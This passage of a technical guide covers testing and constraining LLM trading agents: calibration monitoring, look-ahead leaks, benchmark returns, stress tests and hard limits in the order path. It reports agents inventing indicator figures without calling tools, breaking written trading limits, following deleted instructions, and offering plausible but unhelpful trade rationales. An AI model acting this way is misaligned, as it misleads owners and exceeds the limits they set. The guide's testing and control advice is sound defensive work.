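This bound holds whatever the market does, even if someone chooses the outcomes to make the method fail. In the example, the bound after 250 trading days is 0.95 / 12.5 = 7.6 percentage points, so the miss rate for the year lies between 2.4% and 17.6%. After ten years the bound is 0.8 points. With a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, the bound takes about 72 years to shrink to one point, although actual coverage usually gets close to the target much sooner.

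The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so coverage can fall below 90% on a given day, in a crash, or on the trades the agent selects. If an agent makes 250 forecasts in a year and misses only on 25 consecutive days of a crash, its coverage for the year is still exactly 90%. The proof also requires an infinitely wide range whenever α(t) falls below zero, so a developer who caps the range loses the guarantee.

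Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share volatility. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, fixed conformal ranges failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage for the adaptive ranges stayed near 90%. But the researchers averaged coverage over two years at a time, which can hide several bad weeks.

### Coverage in a crisis

Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the gap between each day's high and low price for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US shares from 2012 to 2025. They put a prediction range around each forecast using adaptive conformal inference and the last 250 errors. Overall, the ranges contained the actual gap 90.0% of the time in both groups. But on the 156 days that followed a close of 30 or more on the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, this fell to 75.8% for the funds and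 77.6% for the shares. These days made up 4% of the sample, so they barely affected the average.

Adaptation did help, since coverage for the funds on those days was only 69.9% with a fixed α. The main problem was that the last 250 errors often included few from earlier crises, and three of the 13 stress episodes began with none. When Han and Lin reserved part of the memory for errors from past periods of similar volatility, coverage rose to 84.8% for the funds and 86.2% for the shares, with ranges about 30% wider. Using every past error from similar periods raised coverage to 90.1% and 90.9%.

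A limit of 250 errors makes sense for a system with very little memory, but a trading agent that forecasts once a day can store decades of errors in a small file. Its deployer should keep them all and use those from market conditions similar to current ones. The evidence is still limited, covering only 13 episodes in one country, and a new kind of crisis may produce errors unlike any on record.

*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) applied the adaptive method to 99% VaR for the US stock market from 2018 to 2024, with a target of exceptions on 1% of days.

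| VaR model | Exceptions before | Exceptions after | Average VaR before | Average VaR after | Exceptions after, most volatile fifth of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.83% | 1.48% | 3.41% | 4.57% | 2.29% |
| GARCH, a volatility model | 1.94% | 1.14% | 2.60% | 3.30% | 0.29% |
| Machine-learned trees | 4.05% | 1.14% | 1.98% | 3.79% | 1.14% |

The correction brought all three models closer to the target, but it raised the average VaR by 27% to 91%. A bank would have to hold more capital against the larger figure, and an agent with a fixed risk budget would have to trade less.

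With historical simulation, the remaining exceptions came mostly in volatile periods. Schmitt explains that the adaptive method widens the limit only after losses have passed it. Giving recent errors more weight cut exceptions in the most volatile fifth of days from 2.29% to 1.14%, though that is a fall from eight days to four. None of the corrections stopped exceptions from clustering under historical simulation. The GARCH model raises its forecast when volatility rises, and its exceptions came mostly on calm days. Starting with a model that reacts to volatility may therefore matter more than the choice of correction.

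### Late outcomes and the speed of adjustment

An agent that forecasts 20 trading days ahead must wait about a month to find out whether today's forecast was right. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that the method then splits into 20 separate sequences. The result of the first forecast adjusts the 21st, the result of the second adjusts the 22nd, and so on. Each sequence gets 12 or 13 updates a year, and the bound on the long-run miss rate is 20 times looser. In the example with a step size of 0.05, the ten-year bound grows from 0.8 to 15 percentage points.

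A larger step size makes the agent adapt faster but also react more to noise. At 0.05, two misses in a row cut α(t) from 0.10 to 0.01, which extends the range to near the largest error on record. A perfectly calibrated 90% forecaster misses twice in a row about once every 100 days, so the agent would sometimes make this change by chance. At 0.005, the same two misses lower α(t) only to 0.091, but in a real crisis it takes about 11 misses to halve it.

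El Halabi and Brandt measured how much reacting to noise harms estimates in simulations where the pattern of errors never changed. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 made the Winkler score about 7% worse. When each error was correlated with the previous one, large steps worked best if the delay in receiving results was much shorter than the time the correlation took to fade, and small steps usually worked best if the delay was longer than that time. An agent that waits a month for results therefore gains little from reacting strongly to errors whose cause disappears within a week.

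A 20-day forecast can't be checked until the 20 days have passed. If the agent also forecasts one-day and five-day returns, the deployer can see within days whether its errors are growing, although accurate short forecasts don't prove that the 20-day forecasts are accurate.

### Alarms for a live agent

The basic monitor is rolling coverage, the share of the last 100 outcomes that fell inside their ranges. For independent 90% ranges, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, so a deployer might set an alarm at 84%, two standard errors below the target. If coverage drops overnight from 90% to 76%, roughly as it did on Han and Lin's stress days, the rolling figure falls by 0.14 points a day on average and takes about 43 trading days to reach 84%. The stress episodes in their data averaged 12 high-volatility days each, so many would have ended before the alarm went off.

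The deployer should therefore keep separate coverage records for calm and volatile markets and check the volatile record before the next crisis. Keeping separate records for each type of trade also makes sense. El Halabi and Brandt report the worst stretch of 100 forecasts as well as the average, which makes a short failure easier to notice.

Volatility is a poor warning of another kind of failure, in which the model's predictions stop working while the market stays calm. Suppose a model has learned that companies with fast-growing sales outperform, and investors then begin to favour cheap companies instead. The sales figures look the same as before, so the model's predictions and uncertainty scores do too.

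*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), the follow-up to *When Alpha Breaks*, proves that an alarm based only on a model's uncertainty scores for individual predictions cannot beat chance if the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relation to outcomes changes. In simulated trading of up to 100 AI-related US shares, an alarm that averaged these scores separated good days from bad ones with a ranking score of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A rule based on the VIX scored 0.45, and a measure based mainly on how well past predictions had turned out scored 0.72.

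The results behind that measure arrived 20 trading days late. Sanderink also compared predictions with returns before the full 20 days had passed, and raised an alarm when the running total of shortfalls grew too large. This alarm came a median of 25 trading days earlier than the slower measure. Input checks are still worth running because they can immediately catch broken data feeds and unfamiliar markets, but a normal result doesn't show that the model still works.

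### When the vendor changes the model

A correction fitted to one model can make its replacement's forecasts worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that language models often hedge. In one example, a model cut its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises. To offset this, the system used Platt scaling to push forecasts away from 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed correction from that system to GPT-5.1's forecasts, which worsened their Brier score by 1.7%. Forecasts of mutually exclusive events also became less consistent with one another.

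The deployer should request an exact model version where the vendor offers one, and record the version with every forecast. Zając and Dyrek did this with Jev and checked that the vendor's system reported the same version when they asked a second set of questions 19 days later. If the vendor offers only a general name, regularly asking a fixed set of test questions can reveal a sudden change in the answers.

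When a new version arrives, the deployer can run it alongside the old one on the same live questions without letting it trade. Replaying old questions is cheap (Jev's first 373 forecasts cost less than two cents in total) and immediately shows whether the new model gives higher or lower probabilities. Testing whether those probabilities are more accurate requires new outcomes, and the earlier figure of 384 independent forecasts for a five-point error roughly indicates how long that will take.

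The old model's errors are also a poor basis for setting the new model's ranges. The code that sizes positions needs refitting too, as Singh and Rezaeimanesh's results showed. If the vendor withdraws the old version before enough outcomes arrive to test the new one, the new one should start with small positions.

### Reducing positions when coverage fails

An alarm protects money only if it changes what the agent does. One simple method is to set the size of each position from the corrected loss forecast. Suppose an agent may risk $300 on a trade, and the bad outcome in its one-sided range is a 2% fall. It can then buy $15,000 of shares. If recent misses widen the range to a 4% fall, the limit automatically drops to $7,500.

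With adaptive conformal inference and a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row lower α(t) from 0.10 to −0.035, which makes the range infinite and the permitted position zero. The agent then needs seven hits to bring α(t) back to zero, where the range equals the largest error on record. It must keep making and recording forecasts while it isn't trading, or it will have no evidence for resuming. Those hits are weak evidence at first, because an infinitely wide range can't miss, so the deployer should also check whether the outcomes would have fallen inside a normal range.

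Coverage can decline too slowly for this rule to detect, so the deployer also needs a rule for responding to the rolling alarm, such as halving all new positions when coverage falls below 84% and stopping new trades when it falls below 80%. These thresholds are illustrations, and each deployer has to test how often they would have been triggered by chance. Cutting position sizes has a cost even when the alarm is informative.

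In Sanderink's simulation, an on/off rule that held no positions when recent predictions had gone badly kept the strategy out of the market 47% of the time. It reduced the largest fall during crises only from 7.4% to 6.7%, and lowered the Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by volatility) from 2.73 to 1.88. In the final 14 months, the Sharpe ratio was 1.65 with no rule, 0.93 with the on/off rule and −0.34 with a rule that reduced positions gradually. Sanderink suggests that gradual reductions made the strategy miss recoveries. One strategy over 14 months is too little evidence to show which rule is better, and the underlying model did not meet the accuracy threshold set for that period. A deployer who adds a rule that cuts positions automatically should still expect to give up some profit, and should test the rule on the agent's own record before relying on it.

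## Testing an agent before it trades real money

An agent can forecast well and still misread its own account, buy on stale data or send the same order twice. A deployer therefore has to test the whole agent as well as its probability estimates. The safest sequence is to run the agent on historical market data, then on live prices with simulated money (paper trading), and only then let it take small positions with real money.

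| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Behaviour in past crashes, differences between repeated runs, how much of the return comes from holding the market | Real fills, and whether the model remembers the period |
| Live prices, simulated money | Behaviour on news the model has never seen, failures of data feeds and scheduled jobs | Behaviour in a crash unless one happens, and the effect of the agent's orders on prices |
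| Small real positions | Real fills, fees and rejected orders | The cost of larger orders, or skill within any practical time |

### Headlines from the future

A replay is misleading if the agent sees information that no trader had at the time, an error known as look-ahead. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company reports good results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the market closes, these backtests pair the headline with that day's closing price. The simulated agent then buys at a price set before the news came out.

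Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of look-ahead with a simple rule. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat profit estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched by date and trades running from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade on 2026 data, or $32 on a $10,000 position. When Wang made each headline available only from its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close, on which the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade with look-ahead and lost 8.3 without it.

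Wang built a benchmark, rta-bench-1, that shows an agent each headline only after the minute it was published. It also checks whether later data leaked into a run by replaying the model's recorded answers on copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day is random. Everything the agent saw up to that day should stay the same, so any change means later data leaked in. When Wang planted 48 leaks, a version of the test with fixed dates missed 12 because the agents decided only every fifth trading day and none of the fixed dates in 2026 fell on a decision day. After the dates were moved to decision days, the test caught all 48.

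This test can't detect what a model learned about the period in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

The benchmark therefore tests agents on two versions of each period, one with real company names and dates and one blind. The blind version replaces names with aliases and dates with day numbers, and rescales prices to start at 100. Across 43 matched pairs, agents returned 1.3 percentage points more in the named runs, mostly because they kept more of their money in the market. They didn't choose better shares. Memory didn't help these agents, but it might help others, and masking names doesn't hide every clue to the company or period.

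### Exposure and alpha in 91 runs

Six models from four companies each managed $100,000 in up to ten of 56 large US shares. After every fifth market close, each model received prices, indicators, headlines and its holdings. Its orders were filled at the next opening price, with trading costs included. Wang analysed 91 runs over three periods and compared them with an S&P 500 fund (SPY) and a trend-following rule that makes no forecasts.

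| Period | SPY | Models' average returns in blind runs | Trend rule | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally, to 11 November | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the fund in 2022, but an agent that had put half its money in the fund and half in cash would also have beaten it by about nine points. Exposure is the return earned by holding the market or a common style, and alpha is what remains after subtracting it. Wang separated them by fitting this equation to each run's daily returns:

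return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The market term is SPY's return above cash. The other terms are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each b measures how strongly the agent's return moved with its term.

No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by absolute size. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. The agents' timing didn't help either. In 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

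Wang also made 1,000 random versions of each run by replacing the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would average the 50th percentile of these versions, and the runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs landed above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. Shares that the agents sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

The agents preferred shares with good news and gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. But in tests with two models, removing the headlines lowered returns by 0.3 points, and giving each company another company's headlines lowered them by 2.2 points. Both differences were within the margin of error. An agent's plausible explanation for a trade is therefore weak evidence that the information it mentions helped.

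### How long it takes to prove skill

The lack of significant alphas doesn't prove that every agent had none. A single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points after one year. Over T years of similar trading, the standard error falls to 7.2/√T. For a true alpha of 5% a year to reach two standard errors:

2 × 7.2 / √T = 5, so T = (14.4 / 5)² ≈ 8.3 years

As with calibration errors, getting an 80% chance of detection takes about twice as long, or 16 years. In one year, only an alpha above 14.4% would stand out. A deployer will probably have replaced the model long before the test ends, so it makes sense to also score individual trades against random choices.

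Repeated runs don't remove this limit because they all trade the same market days, but they show how much of a return is due to chance. Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the blind aliases) ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Even with the same seed, GPT-5.6 Luna returned 1.5% in one blind run of 2026 and 16.1% in another, although small code changes between the runs may have contributed.

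The benchmark omits the strongest models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Its agents also had no tools, long-term memory or private data. A stronger model or an agent with better information might have an edge, but its deployer would need evidence of that from tests of that specific agent.

### Following instructions

The agents were better at following a cash rule than at picking shares. In a smaller test with nine shares and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when market indicators were uncertain or pointed to high risk. With this rule, the agent held less stock in all six pairs of runs, by 30.3 points on average, and its largest drawdown shrank by an average of 9.4 points. Returns didn't change measurably. An agent with no alpha could still be useful for carrying out a plan its owner already trusts.

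An agent may still break a rule on some decisions even if the rule has a reliable effect on average. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models written trading limits and used a program to check each decision over 30 days of paper trading. The share of decisions that passed the strict limits ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one common failure, a model exceeded the limit on a single asset because it had miscalculated how large the position would be after the order.

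Testers have to check an agent's orders because its returns don't show these failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had returns within 0.03 percentage points of each other, but their pass rates were 88% and 68%.

### A 34.5% gain without a language model

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-trading account that gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, when SPY gained 14.4%. The account concentrated on about ten shares that had recently risen the most. Its largest drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for SPY, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.46, compared with 2.10. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years. This window lasted about 0.47 years, so the standard error is also about 1.46, and the account's Sharpe ratio is only about one standard error above zero.

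The system includes two analysts that run on Claude Haiku 4.5, but no language model influenced these trades. Throughout this period, the account used deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed formulas that take over when a model's answer is missing or unusable. The 34.5% is therefore evidence about a rule for buying recent winners.

Jia and colleagues also replayed the period with the analysts switched on. The portfolio returned 55.5% with their scores and 56.4% without them. Letting the model set the cash reserve raised the return to 58.7%, but a constant 5% reserve returned 59.0% without a model. The differences between the model-assisted versions and the fallback version were well within the margin of error.

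The replay's return was 25.8 points higher than the account's over the same dates. Part of the gap arose because the account made no trades for 17 sessions in March and April, when only a reporting job was running. Paper trading can expose this kind of fault, which doesn't show up in a replay that assumes every order arrives.

Live trading arenas let several models trade on the same live prices, which rules out look-ahead. Jiang, Zou and colleagues ran one with simulated money for seven weeks from November 2025 (*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, GPT-5 lost 1.0% and SPY gained about 4.3%. Seven weeks is too short to tell whether DeepSeek-V3 had skill or happened to hold the right kind of shares, and nobody can rerun those weeks with another seed. Rankings also change quickly. In one set of accounts in Zhao and colleagues' 30-day test,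 pairs of models swapped ranks 21 times.

### Stress tests

A stress test deliberately puts the agent in a bad situation and checks what happens to its orders and positions. The tests should include a replay of a market crash, preferably with the model unavailable for part of it. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for a model's answer.

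A test on past prices can also understate a crash because the agents' trades don't move those prices. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The three models they tested also sold a whole position after one fake headline. A tester can plant such a headline and check whether the agent looks for a second source before it trades.

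Missing tools can lead a model to invent data. *POIROT* (2026) examined TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play the roles in a trading firm. Two of its analysts reported indicator values without calling the tools that supply them. The tester should therefore compare the figures in an agent's reasoning with the logged output of its tools. The tester should also check the dates, since one TradingAgents feed supplied company results from after the simulated date.

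*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests such failures systematically by injecting faults on a repeatable schedule. The faults include timeouts, unavailable tools, incomplete answers, stale data and contradictory evidence. A separate test replaces correct outputs with plausible wrong ones, which cause no error message. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to trading agents. It falsifies one component at a time, such as the news or the record of past trades, and compares the result with an unaltered run.

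*ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. But when an order times out, the broker may already have received it, and an agent that retries could buy twice. The agent first has to check whether the original order went through.

Malformed replies are common enough to need their own test. In Jia and colleagues' system, up to 27.7% of the news analyst's replies were unreadable when the prompt contained the most headlines. Shorter reply formats made answers easier to read, but shortening the market analyst's format also changed some of its recommendations, so the deployer should retest the decisions after changing a format. The log should record whether each decision came from the model or a fallback. Otherwise, the deployer may credit the model with the fallback's results.

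The last stress test runs the agent several times on the same inputs. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that chose whether to buy, hold or sell bitcoin once a day through 2025. Each model ran five times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make it always choose its most likely next word. Pairs of Gemini 3 Pro runs chose the same action on only 36% to 48% of days, and one run lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even.

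GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 88% agreement. But it chose "hold" on more than 80% of days. Two runs that chose "hold" at random 80% of the time, and split the rest evenly between buying and selling, would agree on 66% of days. GPT-5.2's returns still ranged from about −20% to +5%. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest having the model write its strategy as code. The same market data then always produces the same orders, and the deployer can test the code before using it.

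### Small real positions

An agent that passes these tests can start trading with an amount its owner can afford to lose. This stage is mainly to check that real fills, fees and holdings match the agent's own records, and that the owner can stop the agent while orders are open. Profit at this stage is weak evidence of skill, for the reasons above.

An agent that gets good prices on small orders may not get them on large ones. Wang's benchmark estimates an order's price impact as the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of average daily volume. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, an order for 0.01% of that volume costs about 0.02% of its value, while an order 100 times as large costs about 0.2%. The deployer should therefore increase positions in steps and compare the actual cost with the estimate each time.

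### Pass-or-fail checklist

The deployer should set every threshold before testing starts. An agent that fails any test doesn't move to the next stage, and the tests start over if the model or prompt changes. The deployer should also test for illegal conduct.

| Test | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead | The leak test finds nothing on decision days and catches leaks planted on purpose |
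| Model memory | The claimed results hold on dates after the model's training cutoff |
| Probabilities and ranges | They match outcomes over enough independent forecasts |
| Exposure and alpha | Its alpha is at least two standard errors above zero, or the case for using it doesn't depend on alpha |
| Repeated runs | The worst of at least five runs on identical inputs stays within the loss limit |
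| Crash | Losses in the 2020 and 2022 replays stay within the limit, and trading halts with the model switched off |
| Stale or false data | It places no order on data older than the set age or on a single unconfirmed headline |
| Missing tools and timeouts | It invents no figures and sends no duplicate orders |
| Malformed replies | No unreadable reply becomes an order, and the log identifies every fallback |
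| Trading limits | No order that breaks a strict limit reaches the real or simulated market |
| Paper trading | It runs for the full planned period without an unexplained gap in its orders or records |
| Small real positions | Fills, fees and holdings match its records, and the owner can cancel open orders and stop new ones |

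## Enforcing limits outside the model

A deployer can put a trading limit in the agent's prompt or in the order path, the software between the model's decision and the market. Code in the order path does the same calculation every time, but a limit in the prompt is unreliable. Even the best model in Zhao and colleagues' paper-trading test broke its strict limits on 11% of decisions.

### Two fleets and 6,400 positions

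In September 2026, Barton and colleagues at the DX Research Group published a record of how agents behave under both kinds of limit. The group runs the platforms it studied, and outsiders can see only summary data.

In the first fleet, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency. For 21 days from 26 February 2026, one agent per account traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens with no business behind them. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, and each swap cost 2.3% in fees. At the end, 16% of accounts were in profit.

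The second fleet opened in June 2026 and trades perpetual futures, leveraged contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Users had created up to 599 agents by mid-August, with roughly 100 active at a time. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. A few users also traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. The findings on leverage and liquidation come from 6,400 positions that the fleet closed by 24 July. Real and simulated money are not separated in the analysis. The fleet lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, or $148,000 before fees.

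Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving in the previous 24 hours:

| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
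| 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Five times leverage carries very different risks in the top and bottom rows. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24 times the hourly one, or 1.5% for the least volatile assets and 8.6% for the most volatile. At 5× leverage, those moves equal 7.5% and 43% of the agent's own money. The agents also took slightly larger positions in volatile assets.

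Leverage mostly followed users' settings, rising with the risk slider and closely tracking any figure they named in their instructions. Liquidations were concentrated among agents that followed price momentum and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had none in 411 positions. Because users chose these settings, the comparison doesn't prove that lowering the slider would have prevented the losses, but it does identify a configuration that a deployer can check for before an agent starts trading.

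The laboratory then tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. The new prompt required each agent to calculate and state its liquidation distance, the price move that would trigger liquidation, before opening a position. The agents stated it in only 45% of cases, and their positions were the same size whether or not they did. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents may have stated it more often on aggressive trades, but it clearly didn't restrain them.

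In the first fleet, the activity slider limited how often an agent traded, regardless of its owner's written instructions, but in the second, those instructions routinely overrode the frequency slider. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that was no longer in its settings. A user who lowers a slider or deletes an instruction therefore can't rely on the model to apply the change.

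### A stop, a target and a quota error

Changing the order code to add a bracket worked better. A bracket is a pair of exit orders attached to a new position, and this one closed the position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. It added 39 basis points per position (error margin 21 to 57) compared with what the same positions actually earned, or $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

About 60% of the gain came from the 205 liquidated positions, which the bracket would have closed earlier, and the rest came from ordinary positions. None of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested made the fleet profitable, and the best still lost about 10 basis points per position. The size of the gain is uncertain because the simulated accounts always got the current price, while a real stop order often fills at a worse one. But the simulation also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have,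 so real liquidations could be more frequent.

The bracket then failed because the platform placed the protective order in a separate step, after opening the position. During one 48-hour window, that second step hit a quota and the software didn't retry it, which left 24 of 35 new positions unprotected. Barton and colleagues propose sending the position and its protection as one instruction that succeeds or fails as a whole. Where a broker doesn't offer this, the order path can check for the protective order within a few seconds and close the position if the order is missing.

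### The order path for a $100,000 account

Suppose an agent manages $100,000 in US shares and can borrow another $50,000. The limits below are examples that its owner could start with and should adjust using the agent's paper-trading record.

| Control | Failure it catches | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | A wrong ticker, or an obscure share that a planted post recommends | 100 large shares and five index funds |
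| Price band | An order based on a stale price or a misplaced decimal point | Within 1% of a quote less than five seconds old |
| Order size | A wrong quantity | $5,000 |
| Position cap | Overconfident sizing, or many small orders for one share | $400 divided by the share's daily volatility, up to $20,000 |
| Leverage cap | Too much total exposure for market conditions | $1,500 divided by average daily volatility, up to $150,000 |
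| Order rate | A loop, or constant buying and selling | 20 orders a day, five of them reserved for closing positions |
| Daily loss limit | A strategy that has stopped working | $3,000, including losses on open positions |
| Duplicate detection | A second order sent after a timeout | One order per decision |
| Kill switch | A fault that the other controls missed | New orders stop at once, whether or not the model responds |

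**Permitted instruments.** The list should contain only assets that the owner has tested the agent on and that the agent could sell quickly. For example, it could quickly sell a $20,000 position in a share with $20 million of daily trading, since the position is only 0.1% of that volume. Options need extra rules because some can lose far more than they cost. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) recommends refusing market orders on options with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, and tightening limits as the options near expiry. The assets shown to the agent also affect what it trades. In the second DX fleet, 46.5% of new positions were in the nine assets on a short list that the software displayed, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

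A **price band** blocks orders priced too far from the market. If a share is trading at $50 and the band is 1%, the order path refuses any purchase above $50.50, so an agent's offer of $500 would be rejected. The order path should also convert market orders into limit orders at the edge of the band. Too narrow a band will block trades when prices move quickly, so the owner can set it slightly wider than the price moves that occurred between decision and order in paper trading.

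**Order size.** If the agent's plan is to buy 100 shares at $50 but it sends an order for 10,000, the order-size limit blocks the $500,000 order before it reaches the broker. The owner can set the limit just above the largest order the agent placed correctly in testing. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends that a system also refuse every order for an instrument that has no size limit yet. Otherwise, the agent can buy any amount of an instrument whose limit is blank.

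A **position cap** limits the total value of one share the agent can hold. An order-size limit alone fails if the agent splits a large order into small ones. The cap is $400 divided by the share's daily volatility, up to a ceiling of $20,000. At $400, an ordinary daily move against the position loses about 0.4% of the account. Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, and the agent is so confident that it tries to buy $100,000 of it in 20 equal orders. The cap is $400 / 0.02 = $20,000, so the first four orders go through and the fifth is refused. If volatility doubles to 4%, the cap halves to $10,000. The ceiling limits the position when a share's low volatility understates its risk.

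A position cap has to count orders the market hasn't filled yet. An agent with a $15,000 position and an open order for another $5,000 has already reached a $20,000 cap. Caps also limit how much an agent can lose by acting on a mistaken probability. The trading agent that Wang and colleagues built for Polymarket applied one cap to each trade and another to all contracts on the same event. Without the second cap, an agent could make the same bet five times through five related contracts.

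**Leverage cap.** At an average volatility of 1% a day, the agent can hold $150,000 of shares, or 1.5 times the account. At 2% it can hold $75,000, and at 4%, $37,500. The formula treats all positions as if they move together, which is roughly what happens in a crash. Barton and colleagues recommend scaling leverage to volatility in the order tool, but they hadn't yet reported a test of it. Smaller positions are a safer response to volatility than wider stops, which they found made results worse by 69 basis points when used on the most volatile quarter of positions.

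**Order rate.** An agent caught in a loop will stop once it uses up its 20 orders for the day. But 20 orders of $5,000 add up to $100,000 of trading. If each trade costs 0.1%, an agent that reached the limit on all 250 trading days in a year would spend $25,000, so the owner also needs an alert when the agent trades more than it did in testing. Five orders are reserved for closing positions because a quota that blocks exits creates the same problem the DX platform had.

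The daily loss limit of $3,000 is twice the typical daily loss for an agent using its full leverage allowance. If returns follow a normal distribution, such an agent will reach the limit through bad luck alone on about one day in 22, or 11 days a year. A limit of $1,500 would stop it on nearly a third of days. Because the daily limit resets each morning, an agent could lose $2,900 a day for ten days without reaching it. The owner therefore also needs a limit on the account's drawdown, such as $10,000. Wang and colleagues' agent opens no new positions once it passes a drawdown limit.

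**Duplicate detection.** The order path gives each decision an identification number before first trying to send the order. If the broker doesn't reply, a retry uses the same number, and the order path blocks the retry until it has checked whether the first order arrived. A reply doesn't prove that the order succeeded. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported that they had gone through.

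The kill switch has to run separately from the agent, with its own login to the broker, so that it still works when the agent's server hangs. It should trigger automatically if prices stop arriving or the broker's record of the holdings differs from the agent's. The owner also needs to be able to trigger it by hand. FIA treats the switch as a last resort when the other controls have failed.

These controls limit most losses, but they can't prevent losses from a gap in the price. If the agent holds $20,000 of a share that closes at $50 and opens at $35 the next day, it loses $6,000. That is twice the daily loss limit, which can only stop further trading. Only the position cap reduced this loss, which would have been $30,000 if the agent had held the $100,000 it requested.

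### Keeping the limits out of the model's reach

The agent's login should let it send orders to the order path, but not contact the broker directly or edit the file that holds the limits. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader who can then override them, from hard blocks, which stay in force until the firm's risk and compliance staff have reviewed the limit. Nearly every limit on an agent should be a hard block, because a model that can override a warning may do so.

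According to the briefing, firms should also set their limits for the full range of signals an AI model might produce. In the $100,000 account, this means checking that the worst case is tolerable when the model outputs 100% confidence for everything. The limits then don't depend on whether the model is calibrated.

Some prototypes use a language model to turn a written risk policy into code. *Agentic Trading* objects that this code should be predictable, yet it depends on how the model interprets the policy, so two runs may produce different limits. Using a model to draft the rules once is reasonable if a person then checks them and the order path runs the approved version without the model.

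### The US and EU rules

Two sets of rules already require financial firms to have many of these controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* covers brokers with direct access to securities markets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
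| Limits on orders | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker, price and size limits, and a check for duplicates | Price bands, maximum value and volume, and a maximum number of messages |
| Repeated trading | Price and size limits can apply over a short period | Trading stops after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee restarts it |
| Emergency stop | Not specified | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
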